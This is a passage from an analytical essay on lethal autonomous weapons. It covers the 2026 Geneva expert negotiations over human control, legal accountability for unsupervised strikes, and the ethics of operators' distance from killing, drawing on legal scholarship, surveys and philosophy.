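Most of the states that spoke took positions between those of Israel and Sri Lanka, and many did so by distinguishing direct from indirect control. Direct control means something like steering or overriding the weapon, for example with an abort command. Indirect control includes the limits that people set on the weapon, such as a 40-minute timer that a planner programs.

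Canada held that people could act before or during an attack, and that they use their judgement to decide which form of control the circumstances require. The United Kingdom preferred the term "measures of control", meaning measures that put human judgement into practice. It warned against focusing on one moment in a weapon's life, since much of the control lies in how armed forces govern their people and equipment. The ICRC agreed with several states that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but held that people must control its effects in a specific attack. It shared New Zealand's concern that compliance should lead to action and not stop at a determination.

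Three days later, Türkiye said it could join the consensus on the understanding that control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of use, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September.

Hardly any states were asking for a person to control the weapon directly at all times, and Ireland, Norway and Pakistan said explicitly that they were not. The disagreement is over the narrower question of whether indirect control can be enough by itself when circumstances change during a long flight. Canada's and the United Kingdom's statements are compatible with either answer.

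The reversed word order mattered for the same reason. Israel feared that "human judgement and control", as a single concept, would suggest continuing human control over the weapon. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" before it could include a machine controlling itself. Finland used the word in much that way at the same meeting, saying that a weapon's onboard intelligence and self-control could abort an attack at any point. Such a feature could save lives, but it would follow rules that people wrote before the flight.

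### The American proposal

The United States offered its own text on intervention that afternoon, although it is often grouped with the opponents of supervision. It acknowledged Ireland's concern that a long time could pass between the human judgement and the strike. Under its proposal, people would, to the extent feasible, redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene, as the rules on attacks require. The United States based this on language the group had accepted in 2019.

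The American delegate said that a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects and steps to limit civilian harm are always necessary, but that intervention and self-destruction are sometimes not feasible. The United States also opposed a fixed duty to make deactivation timely. It would only require people to neutralise a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer serves its military purpose.

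The remaining difference between the American and Norwegian texts is fairly small, but the word "feasible" can conceal large differences in practice. That wording would also keep the gap that existing law leaves for states that buy only munitions without a communications link.

The table gives the likely result of each proposal for the munition that searches around the town for two hours without a link.

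| Proposal | What people must do or be able to do | Is the flight allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Act on their judgement throughout the operation | Probably not |
| Norway | Act on a new judgement when changed circumstances require one | Probably not over the town, perhaps over empty desert |
| United States | Monitor the weapon and intervene where feasible | Yes, if a recallable munition was not practicable |
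| Chair, 1 September | Determine from the expected effects that the use will be lawful | Yes, if the commander properly judged the whole flight lawful |
| Israel | Make sure that the use complies with the law | Yes, if it does comply |

Norway's version seems the best of these because air defence systems could comply with it, yet it would not allow a decision made at launch to stand for hours regardless of what happens. States would still need to agree on how long a flight may last before a change of circumstances becomes likely enough to matter.

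### Requirements or suggestions?

The experts also disagreed about whether states have to take the listed measures. The ICRC insisted that each measure applies to every autonomous weapon, though the details will vary. It argued that the measures are already so general that states cannot dilute them further. Pakistan did not want states to be able to pick and choose among them. Israel saw them as practical tools for some circumstances and asked to add "where appropriate". Australia could not accept wording that made them compulsory in all circumstances.

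In den Bosch dealt with this by introducing the list in words that made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Norway praised the solution as clever, and it was clever diplomacy, but an officer could not tell from it whether a munition needs a self-destruct mechanism.

The December draft included a limit on the number of engagements, but the September version dropped it and mentioned only the scale of the operation, types of targets, duration and geographical scope. The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria asked for the limit to be restored, while Denmark welcomed its removal. Norway argued that a weapon's results stay closer to what the commander intended if it may carry out only a set number of engagements before somebody authorises more.

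The deletion is a loss, especially for fleets of reusable drones. In the earlier example of 50 drones with a software fault, limiting each drone to one strike would have cut the wrongful strikes from 200 to 50, even without a link. "Scale of operation" could cover the same thing, as Norway conceded, but a state could also read it to mean only the size of the force.

### What the experts adopted

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons because some delegations would not accept "shall" and others feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. The requirement for human control therefore moved from paragraph 36 to 35. Switzerland and Austria called the draft a minimum basis for going forward, while South Korea, France and Canada were ready to accept it.

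The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported on 6 September that the text was not yet public. Statements by those involved show how the requirement developed before the report was adopted.

| Version | Wording | Requirement | Measures |
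|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Part III, point 6 | Part III, point 7 |
| 7 July 2026 | Human judgement and control | Paragraph 36 | Paragraph 36 |
| Chair's suggestions, debated 1 September | Control and human judgement | Paragraph 36 | Paragraph 38 |
| Evening of 4 September | Control and human judgement | Paragraph 35 | Paragraph 36 |

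The report kept the reversed order. In den Bosch summarized it for the committee preparing the next conference, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is the transcript of his remarks. According to his summary, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, specifies how people exercise them, and lists relevant measures. The phrase "applicable in armed conflict" came from the United States. In den Bosch did not mention a capacity to give effect to human judgement during the operation.

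A short summary leaves out a lot, so his silence does not show that Ireland lost. But given Türkiye's statement on the last evening, the final wording is unlikely to impose a strong duty to keep a person able to intervene. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

The experts made firmer progress on defining the weapons under discussion. In den Bosch recorded that the description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the system can do, not on its designers' purpose or its main function. A drone that can find and attack targets by itself therefore meets the description even if its manufacturer advertises it as operator-controlled. He also distinguished a particular formation that personnel have identified from a general class of targets, and a weapon that chooses targets within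 such a class meets the description. This is close to the American distinction between a specific column of tanks and a model of tank, and makes it harder to pass off a target profile as a human decision about targets.

### The November Review Conference

The states parties took up the report at their Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November (Travers, 2026, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. By the middle of the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

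The UN arms conference ended on 21 November without a treaty mandate on autonomous weapons. States agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reports that the conference left it to experts to recommend the document's legal force. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

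Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it pessimistically. Campaigners were much harsher. Both reactions are understandable, because the experts now have an agreed text to work from after a decade without one, but the states that blocked a treaty mandate in November can also block a treaty in 2028.

At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia said human control was important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide on the forms and methods of control. It also saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The consensus rule means any text needs Russia's acceptance, so an agreed text will probably let states decide that planning before launch is enough, without supervision afterwards.

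States that want a stricter rule could also negotiate one outside the convention. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. Such a treaty could adopt Norway's wording, or even Ireland's. It would bind only the states that joined, and the countries building the most autonomous weapons would probably not join, at least at first. Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

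## Who is accountable for an unlawful strike that nobody was watching?

Whichever rule states adopt, some autonomous weapons will kill civilians unlawfully. The Geneva drafts affirm that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, so it must rest with people. But if nobody was watching the strike, perhaps nobody did anything a court could convict them for. Critics use the term "accountability gap" for an unlawful killing that nobody can fairly be blamed for.

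### Sparrow's argument

The best-known version of this worry comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, controlled by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft makes no targeting error. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to charge instead. His argument runs as follows:

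1. Nobody can fight a war justly unless somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it. Otherwise, Sparrow writes, we treat our enemies "like vermin".
2. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyer accepted the risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control.
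3. The commander accepts the risk that a weapon will go astray, as with artillery. But the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame an officer who did not control the choice.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and punishment implies suffering. A machine that could suffer in the relevant way would be a moral person, and its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death.
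5. Nobody can therefore fairly answer for the deaths, and using such weapons is unethical.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too immature to be held responsible themselves.

Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that act for reasons of their own, and he accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go awry. A munition that dives on any signal matching a target profile is much closer to an artillery shell than to a child soldier. Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to find anyone responsible.

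Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the argument even for advanced machines, and they use Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers against him. When children in the Lord's Resistance Army killed people in Uganda and neighbouring countries, its leader Joseph Kony and his lieutenants were responsible, because they had armed and led those children. An adult who hands a learner the car keys and stays at home is likewise to blame if the learner crashes. The reply is convincing about morality, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do has a good reason not to launch it, and launching it anyway is the commander's own choice. But the fault in these examples can be mere negligence, which is usually not enough for a war crimes conviction.

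### What a prosecutor has to prove

In the earlier example, the enemy parks a radar beside a hospital after the launch of a munition that has no communications link. The munition strikes the radar and kills patients, and the harm to them is clearly excessive. The launch helped to cause those deaths, but Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that legal responsibility also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness.

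The most detailed study of how this works for autonomous weapons is *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It compares Additional Protocol I with the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. The table applies its account to the crime of attacking civilians. In each row, a commander sends a munition to hunt for trucks on a road that refugees also use.

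| State of mind | What the commander thinks at launch | Crime under Protocol I? | Crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Wants to kill the refugees | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect intent | Wants to hit soldiers, but is practically certain that refugees will die | Yes | Yes |
| Recklessness | Knows that it may well hit refugees, and accepts the risk | Probably | Disputed, probably not |
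| Negligence | Never asks who uses the road | No | No |
| Unforeseeable accident | Has checked the road, but a hidden software fault sends the munition elsewhere | No | No |

National law can be stricter. Some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others treat carelessness as a disciplinary offence.

The hospital case is harder to prosecute than the refugee case. The radar is a lawful target, so the charge would be a disproportionate attack. Both treaties define that crime as launching an attack knowing that it will cause excessive harm. A commander who realised that a radar might move beside the hospital knew of a risk, which probably does not meet that definition.

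### The operator, the commander, the developer and the state

The operator who launched the munition is an unlikely defendant. Bo and colleagues argue that nobody in a military organisation can check everything, so users may assume that developers and testers did their work in good faith. The case against the operator would be stronger if they had ignored the weapon's manual. If the manual said not to use the munition near hospitals, launching it beside one would be evidence of what the operator knew or intended.

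The commander is a more likely defendant. Launching the weapon without tighter limits on area or time probably breached the duty to take precautions. But that breach is not in itself a war crime under either treaty, although a court may use it as evidence of intent. The treaties' omission matters a great deal for unsupervised weapons, because almost all the precautions anyone can take come before launch.

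Article 28 of the Rome Statute offers another route, called command responsibility. It applies to military commanders who fail to exercise proper control over forces under their effective command. The prosecutor must prove that those forces committed a crime, that the commander knew or should have known about it, and that the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, repress it or report it to the authorities. The "should have known" standard looks promising because it covers a kind of negligence.

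Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, explains why command responsibility under Article 28 probably fails here. A munition cannot form an intention, so it cannot commit the crime for which its commander would answer. Even if a court ignored that problem, the commander could reply that there was no warning of this particular strike and that nobody could have prevented it after launch. Punishing the munition afterwards would be pointless. Some lawyers propose treating the weapon as a subordinate to make the doctrine fit, but this conflicts with a principle that states adopted in Geneva in 2019, which advises against treating such weapons as human. Article 28 works normally if the operator deliberately aimed the munition at patients and the commander ignored the signs, because then a human subordinate has committed a crime.

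A commander's ignorance is also a weaker defence after the first bad strike. Human Rights Watch asks whether an unlawful act by one robot would put commanders on notice about others of the same make. It should if the weapons share software, because they are likely to repeat the mistake. A commander who ordered the same flight after munitions of that model had hit three hospitals would come much closer to having the knowledge that the Rome Statute requires. The accountability gap is therefore widest for a new weapon's early failures, which are also the hardest to foresee.

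The munition's **developers** built a weapon to find military radars, and it did so here, so they bear little responsibility in this case. Suppose instead that an engineer knew the software confused civilian transmitters with radars and said nothing. The Rome Statute punishes people who help commit a crime, for instance by providing the means, but only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it. The engineer is more likely to have kept quiet to meet a deadline. The prosecutor would also have to identify the right person in a large team and connect work done years earlier to the war. An engineer who updates the software during the fighting is more exposed to prosecution.

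Suing the manufacturer is not much easier, at least in the United States, where courts protect a contractor if it built the weapon to detailed specifications the government had approved and did not hide a danger it knew about. According to Human Rights Watch, a company that sells a standard design off the shelf might not get that protection. This could matter as armed forces buy more commercial drones. But such a company could still rely on a separate immunity for combat activities, which protected the maker of the air-defence weapon that shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

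The state that used the munition is much easier to hold responsible. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) restates the basic principle that a state is responsible for any internationally wrongful act it commits. A claimant can rely on failures by several people, such as a poor weapons review, inadequate training and a careless launch, without any individual being convicted. Even Human Rights Watch, which argues that the accountability gap is serious, concedes that assigning responsibility to the state would be relatively easy.

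States disagree about malfunctions, though. The United States has argued that unintended harm from an accident or equipment failure "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland says states remain responsible for unlawful harm from the autonomous weapons they use, including harm from malfunctions. This dispute doesn't affect the hospital strike, because the munition worked as designed. Accountability depends on whether a reasonable commander would have launched it with those limits and the information available that day.

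Legal responsibility also doesn't guarantee that victims can enforce a claim. Relatives of the passengers on Flight 655 could not sue the US government in its own courts, because the government is immune from claims about combat activities. It is also immune from claims about harm in foreign countries and about policy decisions, which probably include the choice of weapon.

### What changes if somebody was watching?

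Suppose the munition had a working link, and its supervisor learned about the hospital 20 minutes before the strike. The prosecutor now has most of what was missing before, because the supervisor knew the harm would be excessive and had the means and plenty of time to stop the attack.

A conviction is still uncertain because the supervisor's offence is a failure to act. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. The Rome Statute has no general rule on failures to act because its negotiators could not agree on one. Bo and colleagues therefore leave open whether failing to suspend an unlawful attack is a war crime in the same way as launching one. Article 28 of the Statute expressly covers commanders who fail to prevent crimes, but a court could convict the supervisor's commander under it only if it found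 that the supervisor had committed a crime.

Supervision can also lead investigators to blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish draws on well-known accidents with complex automated systems, and the press coverage of them, to describe how people can assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over what the system did. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry.

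After the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, an Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for an error that the system's design and the crews' training had encouraged.

Before blaming the supervisor, a court or disciplinary board should establish what the supervisor could see, how much time there was and whether the abort command worked. In the earlier workload estimate, a supervisor responsible for 14 weapons took almost five minutes on average to start looking at an alert. That supervisor does not deserve blame for missing a 30-second intervention window, but whoever assigned one person to 14 weapons might.

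The law gives commanders an awkward incentive to choose munitions without a link, because there is then no supervisor who might learn incriminating facts, and the commander can truthfully say that nobody knew. The sensible response is to examine the choice of weapon as closely as the strike. If a recallable munition was practicable and the commander chose another, the state may be responsible for that choice even when no individual has committed a crime.

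### What can investigators establish afterwards?

Autonomous weapons could make some investigations easier, because their software can record what a sensor detected, which rule the software applied and when. The British government has argued that such automatic records might improve accountability. Machine learning makes investigations harder, because investigators may be able to see a program's inputs and outputs without learning why it classified a bus as a tank.

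A single-use munition destroys its own records when it explodes. Without a link, those records are lost unless the munition transmits them in a short burst just beforehand or carries a recorder tough enough to survive. Wreckage can still provide evidence, as it did with the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, but recovered software does not necessarily show what the operators had ordered.

Fortunately, most of the evidence about blame for the hospital strike would be somewhere else.

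| Question | Best evidence | Likely to survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the area and the two-hour limit? | Launch orders and mission files | Yes |
| Did the commander consider the hospital? | Maps, intelligence reports and legal advice | Yes, if anyone wrote it down |
| Did the commander know how the munition behaves near buildings? | Manuals, training records and test reports | Yes |
| When did headquarters learn that the radar had moved? | Reconnaissance images and message logs | Yes |
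| Which signal triggered the dive? | The munition's own record | Probably not |

The first four answers matter most, because the lawfulness of an unsupervised strike depends mainly on what people knew and decided before launch. An army can therefore investigate a strike properly even if nobody watched it. The missing record would matter much more if the munition had hit an ambulance several streets away and nobody could tell whether the software, a jammer or a badly drawn boundary had caused the error.

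The main obstacle is that the attacker holds nearly all this evidence. States decide how to investigate and do not have to publish the results, and outsiders usually depend on their cooperation. Bo and colleagues report complaints that internal inquiries lack recordings, rely more on military sources than civilian ones and treat each strike as an isolated event. They recommend more use of safety investigations, which look for technical faults, much as after a plane crash, and administrative investigations, which can find systemic failures that fall short of a crime. Both get little attention in this debate, but either would probably reveal more about a faulty weapon than a criminal trial of its operator.

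### Is the gap a reason for a ban?

Human Rights Watch argues in a report that an unsupervised weapon can kill without anybody being liable to punishment. This matters, in its view, because punishment deters future crimes and shows victims that society recognises the wrong done to them. A human soldier who commits a crime is directly responsible even if the commander had no warning, but if a robot takes the soldier's place, nobody has that direct responsibility.

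Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, agrees that there is an accountability gap but disagrees about what it means. In *War torts*, Crootof (2016) expects autonomous weapons to commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and concludes that in such cases no one "can--or should--be held criminally liable". Convicting someone merely because a conviction is desirable would be unjust, which was also Sparrow's reason for not holding the commander responsible.

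Crootof is right about convictions, but the comparison with a human soldier is still partly valid. If the crew of an aircraft had seen the hospital and fired anyway, they could have faced trial. When the munition strikes the same building and kills the same patients, no one has the knowledge that would make it a crime. But a crew firing from beyond visual range might not have seen the hospital either, and then nobody would have been guilty. Autonomy therefore reduces accountability most where people would otherwise have had a good view of the target.

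Simpson and Müller argue that some loss of this kind is tolerable. They borrow the engineering idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that a system ought to have. If a bridge designed for vehicles of up to five tons breaks under a seven-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. But if the heaviest rain in 300 years sweeps away a properly built bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it stronger could do more good elsewhere.

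For weapons, this means that regulators set the required reliability, engineers build to it and commanders stay within the approved conditions of use. Anyone who falls short is to blame for the resulting deaths. A few deaths may remain for which nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller think that using the weapon can still be right if it exposes civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and if that risk is as low as is technologically feasible. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later reply in the journal that published Sparrow's article, likewise denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

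The two conditions are stricter than they first appear. The second seems to require a working link and an attentive supervisor wherever they are feasible and would lower the risk to civilians. Meeting the first requires figures on how often autonomous weapons and human forces wrongly kill civilians in comparable operations, and Simpson and Müller admit that whether the weapons or the humans would do better is a "deep and difficult question". Their argument does not justify fielding an autonomous weapon unless somebody has tested it to a known standard.

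### Can new rules close the gap?

SIPRI's 2022 proposals are the most modest. Bo and colleagues want states to agree on what the law demands of each person involved, share information about how they investigate incidents, and define the knowledge and care they expect from developers, commanders and operators. They also suggest setting out in writing who decides what, and logging those decisions. In their view, an army should not use a weapon whose design prevents an effective investigation.

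These measures would make negligence easier to prove, though they would not turn it into a war crime. If a scheme names one officer who must check for hospitals before launch, and the log shows that the officer skipped the check, a disciplinary board has a clear case. The scheme would also help protect a supervisor from blame for somebody else's decision. Armies could adopt most of these measures without waiting for a treaty.

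Crootof's more ambitious proposal, "war torts", would make states pay for serious violations caused by autonomous weapons, whether or not any individual is guilty. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, extends the idea to lawful attacks that harm civilians, whatever the weapon. She describes the lack of compensation for such harm as an accountability gap built into the law of armed conflict. If the launch towards the hospital had been reasonable, the patients' families would have a claim under this scheme but not under present law.

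Compensation could also influence which weapons states buy. Suppose a state had to pay $10 million for each strike like the one on the hospital. In the earlier comparison, a munition that nobody can recall has a 5 per cent chance of such a strike, so the expected compensation is $500,000 per flight. With recall and little jamming, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent and the expected compensation to $50,000. The state would therefore save money by choosing the recallable version if it cost less than $450,000 extra per flight. Under heavy jamming, recall would reduce the expected compensation by only $50,000, which is reasonable because it would prevent few deaths.

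Human Rights Watch discussed a similar scheme, in which victims would not have to prove fault, and objected that compensation is not the same as accountability and that few governments would agree to it. The second objection is stronger, because governments that have kept their immunity in their own courts are unlikely to let an international body make them pay. The first is weaker because, although a payment does not condemn anybody, condemnation is out of place if nobody did wrong. Simpson and Müller make a similar point about a drug company that sells a valuable medicine with rare side effects. It may owe compensation to the patients it harms without deserving blame.

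The Geneva text, a December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, requires much less. Under the draft, states must ensure individual accountability in line with their existing obligations, and must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may violate the law and to act on the findings. They should also provide guidance, training and interfaces that operators can understand. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots welcomed the measures on interfaces and training, but said that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That claim is too broad, because a commander who knowingly sends an uncontrollable weapon into a town is plainly guilty.

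The measures on training and interfaces could make excuses less believable, because a properly trained commander cannot easily claim ignorance of how the weapon behaves. But the promise of individual accountability adds little where existing law does not make the conduct a crime. The investigations are also internal, and the draft does not require states to keep launch records or show them to anyone else. A small addition to the text could require states to preserve those records and give them to independent investigators when civilians die. Without it, the families of the patients killed would have to rely on the army that carried out the strike to learn why it happened.

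## Is it better or worse for operators to be distant from killing?

A soldier who launches an autonomous munition may never learn that it killed hospital patients. Some philosophers and engineers welcome this distance because it keeps soldiers out of danger and takes fear and anger out of the decision to fire. Others believe that people kill more readily when they cannot see the victim, and that a machine should never decide whether someone dies.

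An operator can be distant from a death in at least four ways. Distance in space is how far the operator is from the person who dies. Distance in time is the time between the operator's last decision and the death. Distance in perception is greater when the operator sees, hears or otherwise learns less about that person. Distance in causation grows with the number of choices, by other people or by software, that come between the operator's act and the death.

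| Person | Space | Time | Perception | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier with a rifle | A few hundred metres | About a second | Sees the target | Picks the target and fires |
| Artillery gunner | Tens of kilometres | A minute or two | Usually sees nothing | Fires at a place that somebody else chose |
| Pilot of a remotely controlled drone | Up to thousands of kilometres | Seconds | May watch the target for weeks | Fires at a particular target |
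| Supervisor of an autonomous loitering munition | As far as the link reaches | Seconds | A video picture at best | Stops the software's choice or lets it stand |
| User of an unsupervised loitering munition | Within the munition's range | Up to several hours | Sees nothing | Sets a target profile and an area |

An American drone pilot in Nevada is physically very far from an Afghan village but close to it in the other three ways. Someone who launches an unsupervised munition from 20 kilometres away is physically much nearer but more distant in the other three ways, so findings about drone pilots may not apply to that person.

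### A duty to keep soldiers out of danger

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that armed forces with a just cause have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft where they can. He relies on a principle of unnecessary risk, which holds that someone who orders a soldier to achieve a good goal should not, other things being equal, expose that soldier to a lethal risk unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. If a drone can do the job as well as a crewed aircraft, sending a pilot over the target exposes the pilot to unnecessary risk.

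Strawser sees nothing fundamentally new in this distance. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014) quotes his view that drones continue "a long historical trajectory of removing a warrior ever farther from his foe". Some critics find it unfair to kill an enemy who cannot hit back, but few people think an army must give up an ambush to make a fight more even.

The principle is convincing for remotely piloted drones but much weaker as a justification for unsupervised weapons. A pilot in Nevada is already safe, so removing the pilot from the decision protects nobody on the pilot's side. Where the enemy hunts operators, as in Ukraine, removing them could save lives. But the risk to a supervisor is unnecessary only if the supervisor contributes nothing to the goal, which includes sparing civilians.

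Suppose a crew that stays within radio range to watch its munitions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed each hour, and its watching prevents one wrongful strike every 200 hours. Over 1,000 hours, withdrawing the crew would save about one crew and allow about five more wrongful strikes. Strawser's principle does not support withdrawing the crew in this case. Simpson and Müller, who defend autonomous weapons, likewise treat the fair redistribution of risk as the crucial moral question. By that standard, it is hard to defend a weapon that makes soldiers safer by putting civilians in more danger.

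### Would a machine without fear behave better?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further than Strawser and argues that autonomous machines could eventually behave better than human soldiers in battle. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain. Designers can leave out anger and fear. A robot also need not distort new information to fit expectations, as investigators suspected a petty officer on the Vincennes had done. Arkin adds that robots fighting alongside soldiers could report abuses, and their presence alone might prevent some.

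To show how low the human standard is, Arkin relies on a U.S. Army survey of troops in Iraq. In August to October 2006, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines answered anonymously. The Army was asking about ethics for the first time in this series of surveys, in order to improve training, according to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*. Arkin's figures include these:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
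|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 per cent also said they had mistreated noncombatants, which here meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so.

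Sources differ on how many of the soldiers would turn in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports 44 per cent, while Arkin's figure implies about 55 per cent. On either figure, a large share would not. The Army interpreted the results more favourably. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said troops were "not acting on those thoughts", which is difficult to reconcile with the tenth who admitted mistreating people or their property.

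The survey recorded what troops said about their attitudes and conduct in one war, during a violent year. It did not measure how often they killed civilians unlawfully. Its main limitation is that it covers only people, and nobody has comparable data on machines. A munition will never kick a prisoner in anger, but it may mistake a civilian truck for a military one, and the survey did not measure how often soldiers make that mistake. Arkin acknowledges that the work is preliminary. He lists several unsolved problems, including how to build software that distinguishes combatants from noncombatants better than people do.

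A person supervising a munition from a safe place has no need to shoot first in self-defence and has probably not just seen a friend die, so the frightened infantryman is also the wrong comparison for many autonomous weapons. An army could get much of what Arkin hopes to gain by removing human emotion if it moved the human further away and left them in control.

Training can also improve soldiers' conduct. In late 2007 and early 2008, commanders in one American brigade in Iraq led their soldiers in discussions of 60 to 90 minutes, built around clips from films such as *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it.

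| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |

The study had no untrained comparison group, and the surveys covered different parts of the deployment, so other factors may have caused some of the change. Soldiers may also have learned which answers their commanders wanted. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that the 2006 figures show a fixed limit on human behaviour. Warner and colleagues also found that frequent, intense combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. This finding supports Arkin's concern about what combat does to people, but it is equally a reason to supervise from a distance.

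### Does distance make killing easier?

Arkin himself worries about what distance does to operators. He writes that technology which lets crews in Nevada bomb Afghanistan and Iraq enables "numbed killing", and cites Dave Grossman, a former U.S. Army officer and psychology teacher. Grossman argued in *On Killing* (1995) that most people strongly resist killing at close quarters, but that this resistance weakens with distance until, at the greatest range, they can pretend they are not killing human beings.

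Part of Grossman's evidence is weak. He relied on the military historian S.L.A. Marshall, who claimed that only about 15 per cent of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired at the enemy in an engagement. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller found no sign that Marshall had collected statistics to support this. Even if the figure were right, it would not show why the other soldiers held their fire, or that they would have fired from further away.

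Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, from the early 1960s, are a better test of closeness. An experimenter told participants to give a man increasingly severe electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know that. When the man was in another room and participants could hear only his pounding on the wall, 26 of 40 went on to the highest shock. With the man in the same room, 16 of 40 did. When participants had to press his hand onto a metal plate, the number fell to 12.

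The man was only a few metres away in every version, so perception and physical contact mattered far more than spatial distance. But the participants were obeying an authority who stood beside them, and they were hurting an innocent person, so we can learn little from the experiments about a trained soldier who believes the target is lawful.

Mary Cummings raised a similar worry about computer displays in *Creating Moral Buffers in Weapon Control Interface Design* (2004). She argued that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" that distances people from the results of their actions and lets them feel less responsible. An operator who clicks on a coloured symbol may not think much about the people it represents, and may feel that the computer made the decision. This differs from automation bias, in which people overlook a machine's errors. An operator affected by a moral buffer could check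 the data well and still care too little about the consequences.

If Cummings is right, the design of a console affects how its operator thinks about killing, so keeping a person there is not enough. An interface could show the street around the target as well as the symbol marking it, and ask the operator to state why the strike is justified. Designers would have to test whether this changes decisions or only slows them down. With an unsupervised weapon, a better display can help only before launch, when there may be no particular person to show.

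Defenders of remote weapons reply that artillery, bombers and cruise missiles have killed unseen people for generations. Small Wars Journal's *RPA Ethics* similarly argues that many alarming objections to drones are really objections to war in general, and often to air war. This is a good reply to the claim that physical distance makes a weapon wrong, but it does not show that distance has no effect on how people behave. Bomber crews in the Second World War burned whole cities whose inhabitants they never saw, and distance may have made that easier.

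Artillery is also an imperfect precedent for unsupervised weapons, which can kill people much longer after the user acts and much less directly.

### What happens to people who kill through a screen?

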